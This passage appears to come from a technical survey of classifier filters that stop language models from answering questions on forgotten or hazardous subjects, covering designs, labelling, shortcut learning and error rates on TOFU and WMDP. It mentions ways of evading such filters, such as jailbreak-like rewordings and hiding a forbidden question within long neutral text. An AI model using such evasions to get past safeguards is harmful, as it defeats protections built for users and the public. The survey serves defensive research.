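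The best pooling method varies across experiments on other classification tasks. These experiments mostly report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), last-token pooling averaged 0.952 over 20 domains, compared with 0.885 for max pooling and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The mean over only the model's response reached 0.932, so most of the gap between last-token and mean pooling came from including the other tokens. No text had more than 512 tokens, so long inputs don't explain the gap.

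Max pooling also did worse than the last token in all six comparisons in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). But the weights were fitted on last tokens, so the experiment mainly shows that a developer should fit the weights with the same pooling the filter will use. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested probes for environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and max pooling worked best for the social and governance tasks, which were harder. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores along a model's written reasoning and found that the mean and maximum were stable but the last-token score was not. This instability matters less for an input filter, which reads a finished query, than for a filter that scores an answer as it is being written.

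It is equally unsettled which layer's embeddings work best. Unlearning researchers have used the final layer and the one before it. Kupssinskü and colleagues got their best results in the first quarter of the layers and suggest that a model encodes facts about particular people early. However, their method alters the hidden states to suppress an answer, and the best layer for that may not be the best for classifying a query.

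### Three designs

Papers use "classifier" for designs that differ greatly in size and in what they can separate.

| Design | What training changes | What it can separate that the simpler design cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a frozen model | One weight per number in the embedding, and *b* | – |
| Small neural network on a frozen model's embeddings | The weights of the small network | Groups that no flat boundary can divide |
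| Fully fine-tuned language model | All weights, including those that produce the embedding | Queries whose frozen embeddings nearly coincide |

The linear head is the same as a linear probe. Its boundary is a flat surface in the embedding space, which has thousands of dimensions, and the filter treats every input on one side as forbidden.

### A linear head: Thaker and colleagues

Thaker and colleagues added a linear head to the same small Llama 2 model that had done badly as a prompted judge. They froze the model and trained one head for each TOFU forget set on a single A6000 graphics card. Each head checked draft answers, as the prompted judges had.

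With two authors to forget, the system refused 97 per cent of forget questions and gave the recorded answer to 99 per cent of retain questions. Both figures were 99 per cent with ten authors, and they were 97 and 93 per cent respectively with twenty. The prompted Llama 2 judge had retain scores of 75, 10 and 21 per cent on the same three sets, so training the head removed most of the over-filtering.

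Despite the 93 per cent result on retain questions, nearly two in five of the head's flags were wrong, in a test where one question in ten was forbidden. With GPT-4 as the judge, the main model gave the recorded answer to 99.5 per cent of the retain questions, so the head must have blocked about 6.5 per cent of them, or roughly 235 out of 3,600. It caught about 388 of the 400 forbidden questions.

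High scores on TOFU are also weak evidence that a head has learned to recognise an author. The benchmark has 4,000 questions, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can divide almost any 4,000 points into any two groups. A head can therefore do well on its training examples without learning anything that applies to a new question about the same person, so rephrased questions are a better test.

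*Learning What to Forget* (2026) found a similar linear pattern at the level of individual tokens. A linear scorer on the final-layer hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model could separate the tokens in TOFU that carry the facts to be forgotten from those that only supply sentence structure. The scorer needed token-level labels, which few organisations asking for deletion could provide.

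Thaker and colleagues trained a head on half of the WMDP questions and half of the MMLU questions. The table gives the main model's accuracy with this head and with their prompted filter. On WMDP, lower accuracy is better, down to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

| Filter | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU, all | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
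| Prompted | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| Linear head, all questions | 32.8 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 55.7 | 50.0 |
| Linear head, held-out questions | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 |

The head does better on biology by almost 15 points and worse on each of the other two subjects by about 3. The formula used earlier for the prompted filter gives a rough estimate of how many questions the head flagged. If the main model got similar instructions for flagged questions, the head flagged between 49 and 80 per cent of the biology questions, 17 to 37 per cent of chemistry and only 8 to 18 per cent of cybersecurity. So it probably missed most of the cybersecurity questions, even though it had been trained on half of them.

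The row for all questions includes those used to train the head. Including them doesn't make the head look better on WMDP, because accuracy is slightly lower on the held-out questions in all three subjects. MMLU accuracy is also lower on held-out questions, at 54.1 per cent against 55.7. If the two halves of MMLU are equally difficult, the head blocked more permitted questions in the half it wasn't trained on.

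These results don't show that trained filters are generally better than prompted ones, or the reverse. The result depends on the subject, and even the head's small loss on chemistry disappears on the held-out questions, where it scores 34.8 and the prompted filter scores 35.3. The comparison is also uneven, because the head was trained on the benchmark's own questions while the prompted filter had only a vague question about college exams.

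Thaker and colleagues compared one weak prompt with one simple classifier head on an old model, and later work has improved on both. AegisLLM's optimised prompt reduced a Llama 3 model's accuracy to between 24 and 27 per cent on the three WMDP subjects. Liu and colleagues used a fully fine-tuned classifier with Zephyr-7B and report 24.7 per cent for biology, 24.4 for cybersecurity and 26.5 for chemistry, with MMLU unchanged at 58.9. Their first classifiers relied on a subject label printed above each question, a fault they later corrected. Both kinds of filter can evidently reduce WMDP accuracy to chance.

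### Making a linear head easier to inspect

A developer can learn very little about why the head blocked a query from a weight on one of 4,096 unnamed numbers. Li, Duan and colleagues therefore pass the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each state into a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros. The nonzero entries tend to correspond to recognisable topics or styles. For each entry, the filter records how often it is active, its highest value so far and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A linear head then scores those records.

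The head takes the prompt and the answer so far as input, so it can react after the answer has begun. Its weights point to individual entries, and Li, Duan and colleagues used them to trace some of the remaining damage on permitted questions to the style of the responses in the training data. A head may therefore block an answer because its style resembles that of the forget set, which a provider would find very hard to detect from error rates alone.

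They also prove a simple bound for any filter of this kind. If the substitute answer leaks nothing, the average leakage on forbidden queries is at most the false negative rate multiplied by the worst possible leakage. Likewise, the average damage on permitted queries is at most the false positive rate multiplied by the worst possible damage. The main model never changes, so only the filter's mistakes can cause leakage or damage.

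### A small neural network: GUARD

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear head with a small neural network. It averages the hidden states from the second-to-last layer over the query's tokens, and the network, which has one hidden layer, computes a score from the average. When the network flags a query, the system blocks key phrases from the forgotten answer as the main model writes. According to the method section, the embeddings come from the model that is to forget, but the appendix names OPT-2.7B, an older open model from Meta, as the source for the classifiers tested.

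A hidden layer lets the boundary bend. Imagine an embedding with a single number *x*, where forbidden queries lie at 1 and permitted ones at 0 and 2. A linear head's total rises steadily with *x* or falls steadily, so its score at 1 is always between its scores at 0 and 2. No threshold can block only the middle. Now add two hidden units, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1), and let

*p* = σ(4*h*₁ − 8*h*₂ − 2).

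The score is 0.12 at 0, 0.88 at 1 and 0.12 at 2. A pattern like this could arise when a few authors to be forgotten are scattered among many similar authors to be kept.

Deng and colleagues trained the TOFU classifiers on the original questions and on variants written by GPT-4o-mini: paraphrases, deliberately confusing versions, versions padded with irrelevant text, and versions with phrases typical of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. When the task was to forget two authors, the 40 original questions about them became 880 forbidden examples, against 86,449 permitted ones. A network trained on this mixture could get a low loss by passing everything, so Deng and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, which made each forbidden example count about 98 times as much as a permitted one.

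The classifiers made no mistakes on the original questions, but those were training questions. The table gives the error rates on the other tests.

| Test | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden and missed: paraphrased | 2.56% | 0.15% | 1.00% |
| Forbidden and missed: confusing wording | 2.56% | 0.65% | 4.29% |
| Forbidden and missed: irrelevant text added | 2.56% | 4.00% | 1.75% |
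| Forbidden and missed: jailbreak phrases added | 0% | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| Permitted and blocked: paraphrased | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| Permitted and blocked: general benchmarks | 0.04% | 0.21% | 0.33% |

With twenty authors, the paraphrase test had 1,600 forbidden queries and 14,400 permitted ones. The classifier missed about 16 forbidden queries and wrongly blocked about 16 permitted ones, for an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than a high score on the original questions, because the paraphrases tested the classifier on new wording. The classifier also made no errors on 217 questions about real authors and world facts.

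The low error rates on general benchmarks are harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues describe the benchmark questions as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but the training data included 10 per cent of the same four benchmarks. A provider's users would ask things that resemble neither TOFU nor those benchmarks. Even if the error rate stayed at 0.33 per cent in practice, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong if one query in a thousand were forbidden.

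It isn't clear how much the hidden layer contributed to this success. On TOFU, names alone are almost enough to identify the prompts to block, and a linear head already did well. The paraphrased training examples may have contributed more.

### Fine-tuning the whole classifier

If the frozen model gives a forbidden query and a permitted one almost the same embedding, no classifier using that embedding can reliably tell them apart, however many hidden layers it has. In the worked example, a forbidden query that also lay at (0.9, 0.4) would always get the same score as the textbook question. Pooling makes such similar embeddings more likely because it compresses a whole query into one list of numbers. The remedy is to train the embedding model as well, so that it learns to separate forbidden queries from permitted ones.

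Liu and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and with a Llama model of 1 billion weights. They updated all of the classifier's weights. This is more flexible but requires fitting many more weights, often to only a few forbidden examples.

On TOFU, their classifiers made no errors on the training questions, the questions about real authors and world facts, or 41,297 questions from eleven general benchmarks. They then tested the TOFU classifier on difficult variants written by people, without training it on any such variants.

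| Variant | Forbidden and missed | Permitted and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| Confusing wording | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| Jailbreak-like phrases added | 7.52% | 1.65% |
| Keywords and short phrases only | 2.51% | 0.28% |

The smaller networks in GUARD missed fewer than 0.5 per cent of forbidden queries with jailbreak phrases, compared with 7.5 per cent for Liu and colleagues' classifier. The test questions were different, so these figures don't allow a fair comparison of the designs. The gap is most likely due to training data, since Deng and colleagues had trained on jailbreak phrases and Liu and colleagues, at this stage, had not. The extra flexibility of full fine-tuning therefore made less difference than the choice of training examples, at least on TOFU.

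Another practical advantage of a model that reads text directly is that the developer can choose which text to give it. *REDaCT* (2026) trains a RoBERTa classifier to find leaks in a reasoning model's written steps. The classifier checks one sentence at a time but also receives the user's prompt and up to two preceding sentences, so it can catch a sentence that leaks information only in context. A prompted judge could also do this, but *REDaCT* rejects that option as too expensive for most deployments.

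Small text classifiers have a limited input length. Liu and colleagues note that theirs examines only the first or last part of a long prompt, so an attacker could hide a forbidden question between two stretches of neutral text. They suggest sliding a window along the prompt and blocking it if any window looks forbidden. This catches the hidden question but makes false alarms more likely. If each window had a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 20 windows would be blocked about 18 per cent of the time.

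Full fine-tuning does not eliminate over-filtering on closely related subjects either. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to block all of MMLU's questions on law, economics or physics and tested them on neighbouring subjects. The economics classifier blocked none of 114 econometrics questions and 2 of 282 on professional accounting. The physics classifier blocked 2 of 145 on electrical engineering. But the law classifier blocked 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions (7.4 per cent), while missing only 8 of 1,534 on professional law.

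Jurisprudence is the theory of law, so it is understandable that the filter mistakenly blocked eight jurisprudence questions. Yet Liu and colleagues report that the main model's accuracy on jurisprudence stayed at 74.1 per cent with the filter in place. If the model had answered the eight blocked questions at chance, its accuracy should have dropped by 3 to 4 points. Either those eight answers happened to leave the total unchanged, or the two results come from different versions of the classifier. In the same test, RMU, the fine-tuning method, reduced jurisprudence accuracy to 37.0 per cent.

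## What the labelled examples must contain

A trained filter can learn the boundaries of the forbidden subject only from the queries its developer has labelled, so gaps and other flaws in the labelling cause errors when the filter is used.

### Why a filter needs permitted examples

A classifier must be trained on permitted examples as well as the forget set, which the developer already has. The loss on a forbidden example is −ln *p*, which falls as the score *p* rises. With only forbidden examples, training can bring the total loss arbitrarily close to zero by raising the constant *b* and ignoring the query. The resulting filter scores every query near 1 and blocks it. Only permitted examples hold the scores down, because they add a loss of −ln(1 − *p*), which grows as *p* rises.

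Permitted examples also determine where the boundary falls. In the linear probe example, the question about modifying a virus lay at (1.2, 0.3), the textbook virology question at (0.9, 0.4) and the question about the French Revolution at (0.1, 0.8). If the developer labels only the virus modification and French Revolution questions, training tends to put the boundary about halfway between them, near (0.65, 0.55). The textbook question then lies on the forbidden side, and there is no training example to correct this. If the developer also labels the textbook question "permitted", training has to fit the boundary into the narrow gap between the two virology questions.

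Permitted examples that closely resemble forbidden ones are called hard negatives. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) measured their value in *CURaTE*. Their filter, which needs no retain set for each task, blocks a query if its embedding is close enough to that of a stored forget request. They first trained the embedding model on pairs of questions labelled as having the same meaning or different meanings. In one version, the pairs with different meanings were unrelated questions combined at random, and in another they were questions that look alike but ask different things. The table gives the results over four benchmarks. Precision is the share of blocked queries that were forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden queries that the filter blocked.

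| Training of the embedding model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its original training | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| With unrelated questions as negatives | 0.58 | 0.998 |
| With look-alike questions as negatives | 0.90 | 0.93 |

With unrelated questions as negatives, 42 per cent of the blocks were mistakes, a higher share than with no extra training. Two random questions rarely share a topic, so the model could separate those pairs by topic alone, without learning to distinguish questions on the same topic. Training with look-alike questions cut the share of mistaken blocks to 10 per cent but raised the share of missed queries from 0.2 to 7 per cent. The tests probably favour this kind of training somewhat, because Bae and colleagues added look-alike permitted questions to each benchmark. Precision also depends on the threshold, and a stricter one might have narrowed the gap.

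Difficult examples are useful on the forbidden side too. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier for sensitive documents rather than an unlearning filter, but the problem is the same. The classifier's developers generated 2,500 safe documents that looked dangerous, 3,000 dangerous ones that looked safe, and 900 borderline cases such as partly redacted files. Such examples made up 7.8 per cent of the 78,358 documents in the final training set.

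Retain data is harder to collect in practice than in benchmarks. TOFU's retain set is every author not selected for forgetting. A provider has to choose a sample from everything its users might ask, and the most valuable examples, the near misses, are the hardest to think of in advance. Bae and colleagues count between 150 and 3,800 retain examples in the four benchmarks they use, and object that collecting such data delays the response to a deletion request.

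Some queries fit neither label because they ask about both forgotten and retained material. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, joins pairs of TOFU questions so that each query asks about one forgotten author and one retained author. A filter must either block the whole query, which withholds a permitted answer, or pass it and release a forbidden one. The paper argues that testing forget and retain questions separately rewards methods that only tell the two sets apart, and reports that many apparently successful methods struggle with the combined queries. Each of TOFU's own questions concerns a single author, so a filter trained on them sees no mixed examples. A developer can label mixed queries as forbidden and accept the loss of some permitted answers, or split each query into its parts before classifying it.

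### Labels for a prompted filter

A prompted filter can run without labelled examples because a description of the subject takes their place. But its developer still needs labelled queries, some about the subject and some not, to measure how often the filter is wrong. Thaker and colleagues mention that their prompts took some trial and error, and a developer can only judge a trial by running it on queries for which the right decision is known. A fair test then needs a second set of labelled queries, because the developer chose the wording that suited the first set, and error rates measured on that set will be too low.

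That set may have to be large. The probability that a filter with a false positive rate of *r* makes no mistakes on *n* permitted queries is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so a filter that makes no mistakes on 100 permitted queries could still have a true false positive rate as high as 3 per cent. In the first worked example, only a tenth of the flags would be wrong at a rate of 0.1 per cent. To support a claim that a filter's rate is that low, a developer needs about 3,000 permitted queries with no mistakes. Liu and colleagues built their classifiers for law, economics and physics from fewer than 300 labelled questions each, so testing a prompted filter properly can take more labels than training a small classifier.

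### Articles in training, questions in use

The labelled examples must match the filter's inputs in format as well as subject. Thaker and colleagues first trained their linear head on the scientific articles that come with WMDP, and it did no better than chance on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions.

Thaker and colleagues suggest that the articles may have been too different from the questions. This is plausible, because an embedding represents a text's format, length and style as well as its subject. Suppose the head gives permitted articles a score of −2 and forbidden ones +2, and that putting the same content into a four-option question lowers the score by 5. The questions would then score −7 and −3, and the filter would pass them all. A lower threshold would fix this. But if the weights that separate the articles don't separate the questions, no threshold would help. They don't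 report which of these happened.

They then trained the head on half of the multiple-choice questions, which produced the results in the previous section. They call this realistic because a provider can feed real user queries back into training. That is partly true, but a new service has no queries yet, and someone has to label the ones that arrive. If the subject is hazardous and rarely comes up, few of those queries will be forbidden ones.

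The change also weakens the comparison with RMU, which used only the articles, so Thaker and colleagues say they are cautious about the results. The held-out half has the same format and came from the same group of experts as the training half, so the results are evidence that the head can recognise more WMDP questions. It is unknown how the head would handle an ordinary user's loosely worded request on the same subject, which could be in yet another format.

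The unit of text in the training examples also matters. Liu and colleagues also built filters to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. For BBC News, they trained the classifier on headlines alone because full articles were too long. The classifier should recognise a query that begins with a headline, but it was not trained on sentences from the body of an article. They suggest training on single sentences instead, as they did for a Harry Potter novel.

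For the novel, Liu and colleagues labelled every sentence longer than ten characters as forbidden. But many sentences in a novel could come from any book, and when they inspected the classifier's mistakes, most were on these neutral sentences. The labels recorded where a sentence came from rather than whether it revealed anything about the novel, so in some of these cases the classifier's decision was arguably better than the label.

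### The subject line

Liu and colleagues trained their first WMDP classifiers on questions in the benchmark's usual template. The template's first line introduces multiple-choice questions and names their subject, which was biology, chemistry or cybersecurity for the forbidden examples. The permitted examples came from MMLU's large auxiliary set, which lacks subject names, and its 285-question development set, which includes them.

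Liu and colleagues included the 285 questions to keep a classifier from relying on the subject name, but Thaker and colleagues found that the classifiers still sorted questions by the subject line alone.

Training cannot prevent this by itself. If one feature separates all the examples, a classifier that uses only that feature has a loss close to zero, and considering the question as well would hardly reduce it further. A test does not reveal the fault either if its questions use the same template. After training on 397 WMDP questions, the classifier reportedly made no errors on 3,571 others or on 1,803 permitted questions, which should have been a warning because the task is so hard.

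Users do not put a subject line above their questions, so in a real service such a filter would have lacked the only information it used. A developer can test for a shortcut like this by changing only the suspected feature of a query. If a question about photosynthesis gets a high score once the subject line is changed to mention cybersecurity, the classifier is relying on that line.

To fix the classifiers, Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to turn WMDP's scientific articles into 3,000 questions in the style of the benchmark. They also generated new permitted questions from MMLU's development set and removed the subject line from all the training examples. They switched the base model to Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta had already trained to detect unsafe requests. They report that the added data significantly reduced the false positive rate but give no figure.

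They changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Thaker and colleagues got nothing useful from the same articles in their original form. The articles probably contained what a filter needs, and the obstacle was their format. A fully fine-tuned classifier may also have handled the material better than a linear head would have.

The near-perfect error rates published for WMDP probably date from before the repair, because the detailed results list a synthetic training set of 300 questions, not 3,000.

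Shortcuts of this kind are easy to introduce whenever forbidden and permitted examples come from different places. The BBC headlines in the forget set ended with a tag naming the BBC, which headlines from other outlets lacked. Liu and colleagues removed the tag and gave both sets the same format before training, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to recognise the tag instead of the headlines.

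### Permitted subjects close to forbidden ones

Even without learning a shortcut, a filter can misplace the boundary where it has few examples. The law classifier from Liu and colleagues wrongly blocked 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions, but none of the 100 on US foreign policy, the 100 on business ethics or the 163 on logical fallacies.

Because these samples are small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 14 per cent for jurisprudence and as high as 3 per cent for foreign policy. But the difference between them is too large to be chance, and it fits the earlier account of how a classifier works. Jurisprudence shares its vocabulary and many of its concepts with professional law, while a question on foreign policy may mention treaties or Congress but is mostly about other things.

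The training data contained little information about this distinction. Liu and colleagues used only MMLU's development set, which has five questions for each of the 57 subjects, and generated further examples from them. The classifier therefore had to learn where law ends and jurisprudence begins from about five permitted questions and the examples generated from them. Foreign policy had no more questions than jurisprudence, but it needed fewer because it lies further from the boundary.

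An overall error rate would not have revealed the problem, because the full test contained 12,387 permitted questions. If the filter had blocked only the eight on jurisprudence, the false positive rate would have been under 0.1 per cent. A developer has to list the permitted subjects closest to the forbidden one and measure the false positive rate on each separately.

Adding more jurisprudence questions labelled as permitted helps as long as their wording or content distinguishes them from the forbidden ones. Some questions on how judges interpret statutes could appear in either exam, and if near-identical questions carry opposite labels, the classifier has no correct boundary to learn. Suppose a share *q* of a group of indistinguishable queries is labelled forbidden. The average loss is then −[*q* × ln *p* + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)], which is lowest when the classifier's score *p* equals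 *q*. The classifier therefore gives all of them the same middling score, and the threshold determines whether the filter blocks all of them or none. More examples cannot resolve this, so the developer has to decide which error to accept.

### Few forbidden examples and many permitted ones

Forget sets are usually much smaller than retain sets. The table shows how many training examples Liu and colleagues used for some of their classifiers.

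| Task | Forget examples | Retain examples | Retain examples per forget example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 2 authors (1%) | 40 | 3,960 | 99 |
| TOFU, 10 authors (5%) | 200 | 3,800 | 19 |
| TOFU, 20 authors (10%) | 400 | 3,600 | 9 |
| WMDP, real questions | 397 | 1,802 | 4.5 |
| MMLU, economics | 10 | 275 | 27.5 |
| Harry Potter novel | 6,819 | 36,209 | 5.3 |
| BBC News | 2,017 | 8,949 | 4.4 |

In the first row, training at first pushes the classifier towards passing every query. Until the classifier finds a useful difference between the queries, it gets the lowest loss by giving each one a score of 0.01, the share of forget examples, which is too low to block anything at a threshold of 0.5.

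Like Deng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues correct for this by weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. A common version multiplies the loss on each example by *N* ÷ (2 × *N*ₖ), where *N* is the total number of examples and *N*ₖ is the number in that example's class. With 40 forget examples among 4,000, each forget example has a weight of 4,000 ÷ 80, or 50, and each retain example has a weight of 4,000 ÷ 7,920, or about 0.505. Both classes then have a total weight of 2,000, and missing one forget example adds as much to the loss as wrongly blocking 99 retain examples with equal confidence. A classifier that cannot tell the classes apart now minimises its loss by scoring every example 0.5 instead of 0.01, so passing everything no longer lowers its loss.

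Weighting doesn't add information, however. The 40 questions still concern the same two people and have the same wording. A labelling mistake in one of them also counts 99 times as much as a mistake in the retain set. And if part of a forbidden subject has almost no examples, as in a version of the WMDP classifier whose training set had only two chemistry questions, weighting the whole class won't supply more.

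Another method is to control how often each kind of example appears. Training usually processes examples in small batches and updates the model after each one. If one example in 100 is forbidden, about 72 per cent of random batches of 32 contain no forbidden example. *REDaCT*, whose classifier detects leaks in a model's written reasoning, avoids this by including two sentences that leak forgotten facts, two refusals and 28 other harmless sentences in every batch of 32. Each update therefore reflects all three kinds, and the classes don't have to be weighted.

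### Tests on unrelated questions

The retain set tests whether a filter lets through questions on subjects close to the forbidden one, but most user questions are about unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues point out that retain examples often resemble forget examples in style and source, even though the two sets do not overlap. For example, GPT-4 wrote the questions about both the forgotten and the retained authors in TOFU. A classifier could separate these questions perfectly and still behave unpredictably when a user asks about physics or how to open a jar.

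This is why they also used the 41,297 general benchmark questions, from sources including MMLU and tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They ran this test after they had finished tuning, so the results could not influence their choice of settings. The TOFU classifiers flagged none of the questions, so the true false positive rate on questions like these is very likely below 0.01 per cent. With only TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and world facts, they could have shown only that the rate was below about 1.4 per cent.

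The result is more convincing for TOFU than for WMDP. The TOFU classifiers had not been trained on any of the eleven benchmarks, but the WMDP classifiers' permitted examples came from other parts of MMLU, which supplies 15,573 of the 41,297 questions. Liu and colleagues left MMLU out when testing the classifiers meant to block law, economics or physics, leaving 25,724 questions. Even the full set consists of tidily worded, exam-like questions, with few of the pasted emails, follow-up questions and misspellings that users also send.

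### Reworded queries

A classifier trained on one version of a question may fail to recognise another, and testing only the original wording does not reveal this. Bae and colleagues found this problem in O3, an unlearning method that uses a detector to decide how strongly to apply a set of extra weights. O3 reduced accuracy to between 5 and 21 per cent on the original forget questions about four sciences, but it lost much of its effect when they paraphrased the questions.

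Liu and colleagues tested their TOFU classifier on the variants written by people, then trained it on further rewordings and repeated the test. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had generated these rewordings without any information about the test's contents. The researchers also trained the WMDP and Harry Potter classifiers this way, but they report no figures from before that training. The table shows the percentage of forbidden queries that each classifier missed.

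| Kind of change | TOFU, before | TOFU, after | WMDP, after | Novel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Confusing wording | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.81 |
| Extra context | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Jailbreak-like phrases | 7.52 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 2.63 |
| Keywords and short phrases | 2.51 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.18 |

The rates were already low before the extra training, except for queries with jailbreak-like phrases, which improved the most. The percentages fit a test with about 400 forbidden queries of each kind. If so, the number of missed queries fell from about 30 to 7 for jailbreak-like queries and from 6 to 2 for rephrased ones. The second difference is small enough that it could be chance.

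After the extra training, the TOFU classifier also wrongly blocked fewer permitted queries, at most 0.08 per cent for any kind of change, down from as much as 1.65 per cent. The classifier therefore did not miss fewer forbidden queries simply by blocking more queries of every sort.

The best feature of this experiment is that a model wrote the training examples and people wrote the test, so the improvement can't have come from memorising the test questions or recognising one model's style in both. But the test questions were fixed in advance, whereas a determined user can try again after a failed attempt. The rates in the table are little help in estimating how many attempts that user would need.

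*REDaCT* tests a different kind of variation, with new questions that each draw on several forgotten facts. The classifier was trained only on traces from the original questions. None of the final answers leaked the forgotten facts. A language-model judge scored the written reasoning, with 1 meaning no trace of those facts, and the average was 0.92 with two authors to forget and 0.99 with ten or twenty. This is useful to a provider that knows whom it must forget but can't predict the questions. The result doesn't extend to new people, because every forgotten author appeared in the training data.

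### Examples written by a language model

Developers rarely have thousands of labelled queries, so they increasingly generate them. GPT-4 wrote nearly three-fifths of the security classifier's training documents, and the classifier's developers checked these against their list of categories and removed any that duplicated real documents. A generated example is labelled according to what the developer requested, so the label is wrong if the model misinterprets the request or if its safety training makes it write a less dangerous document than requested.

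A classifier can also learn to separate examples by their source instead of their content. In their first synthetic version of the WMDP classifier, Liu and colleagues used 300 forbidden questions written by GPT-4 and took the permitted ones from MMLU, so the classifier could have separated them by GPT-4's style. They report that it did almost as well as the one trained on real WMDP questions, but both could rely on the subject line, so this is poor evidence that synthetic questions can replace real ones. The later version reduced the risk by using generated questions for both the forbidden and the permitted examples.

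How a model generates the text can matter as much as which model generates it. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compares several kinds of forget set for fine-tuning methods. Synthetic textbook-style text generally worked better than either lists of key facts generated from a keyword or passages picked from large text collections. It worked nearly as well as the expert-chosen material for WMDP, and sometimes better. This finding may not apply to filters. Fine-tuning acts on what the model knows, so prose about the subject is suitable training material. But a filter has to recognise queries, and textbook prose is closer to the articles on which the linear head failed than to queries.

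### Labels made by a language model

A language model can also label existing text. *REDaCT* split a model's reasoning about the authors in TOFU into sentences and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label them once, in advance. It then trained RoBERTa, which has only 125 million weights, on the labels, so that a large judge didn't have to run on every sentence as the model worked. Researchers often call the large model in this setup the teacher and the small one the student.

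For each question about a forgotten author, the teacher receives the question, the reasoning and a list of the facts to be forgotten. It breaks each sentence of the reasoning into factual claims and discards any that the question already contains. If a remaining claim matches a fact on the list, even in different words, the sentence is a leak. For a question about which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, for example, a sentence that only repeats her name would be harmless, but one that gives the genre would be a leak. The teacher stops at the first leak and labels the earlier sentences as harmless. With 20 authors to forget, this produces 400 leaking sentences, one for each question.

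The harmless examples also include reasoning about retained authors and a set of refusals. The refusals are hard negatives, because a sentence such as "I don't know which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in" names the forgotten author and the topic but reveals nothing. When *REDaCT* detects a leak, it steers the model towards such a refusal. If the classifier then flagged the refusal, the system would intervene again, which could make the output incoherent.

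To prevent this, the researchers added a second term to the training loss. Let Δ be the classifier's raw output for "leak" minus its raw output for "harmless". For each pair of a leak and a refusal, the penalty is

max(0, 4 − (Δ_leak − Δ_refusal)).

If a leak has a Δ of 3 and a refusal has a Δ of 1, the penalty is 2. Once the refusal's Δ falls to −1 or below, there is no penalty. Training therefore has to separate leaks from refusals by a clear margin, not just place each on the right side of the threshold.

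The student inherits some of the teacher's errors more than others. It may partly correct occasional random mistakes, because other examples outweigh them. Labelling everything twice also helps. The researchers ran the teacher twice and settled the disagreements by hand. If each run mislabelled 4 per cent of sentences at random, both runs would be wrong on only 0.16 per cent of sentences.

This procedure doesn't catch systematic errors. If the teacher consistently misses hints of a certain kind that give a fact away, both runs give the same label, nobody reviews the sentence, and the student learns to let such hints through. The same happens if a fact is missing from the list, because the teacher isn't allowed to use any other source. The labels also lean towards over-filtering, because the labelling instructions put catching every leak ahead of avoiding false alarms, on the grounds that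 a missed leak does more harm and a reviewer can easily remove a false alarm. But a false alarm that appears in both runs never reaches the reviewer.

Errors that the student inherits from its teacher are hard to see in its results, because it is scored against the teacher's labels. A student that copied every label, including the wrong ones, would get a perfect score. The *REDaCT* classifier comes close to a perfect score. It caught every labelled leak for the two smaller forget sets, and for the largest it reacted one sentence too late in 2 of 400 reasoning traces. These 400 include the traces used for training. The results therefore mainly show that a small model can reproduce the labels, and they are little evidence of whether the labels are right.

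Claude Sonnet 4.6, the teacher, also judged whether the complete system's answers leaked anything, so a blind spot in it could have affected both the training and the final evaluation. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o on 100 responses, and the two models agreed on 94 per cent of the final answers. This makes an error peculiar to one model less likely, but it doesn't rule out errors that both models make. Those would be found only if people checked a sample of the labels, including some for sentences that the teacher labelled the same way every time.

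## Filters built without retain examples

A two-class filter needs examples of permitted prompts to learn to give them low scores, but a developer cannot always get such examples. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* that a provider may have lost access to the model's original training data because a licence expired or privacy law forbids keeping it. Data on the permitted subjects closest to the forbidden one may also be rare or private, and no sample covers everything that users ask a general assistant.

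Unrelated permitted data is a poor substitute for related data. Gao and colleagues tested fine-tuning methods that used about 5,000 retain questions on science. When they replaced 90 per cent of these with common-sense questions, the models lost much of their accuracy on the science they were supposed to keep. Cutting the 5,000 questions to 250 also seriously reduced accuracy. Several researchers have therefore tried to build filters from the forget examples alone.

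### Similarity to a centre

The simplest such filter averages the embeddings of the forget examples, number by number, to get a centre *m*. It then computes the cosine similarity between *m* and the embedding *z* of each new query:

cos(*z*, *m*) = (*z* · *m*) ÷ (|*z*| × |*m*|).

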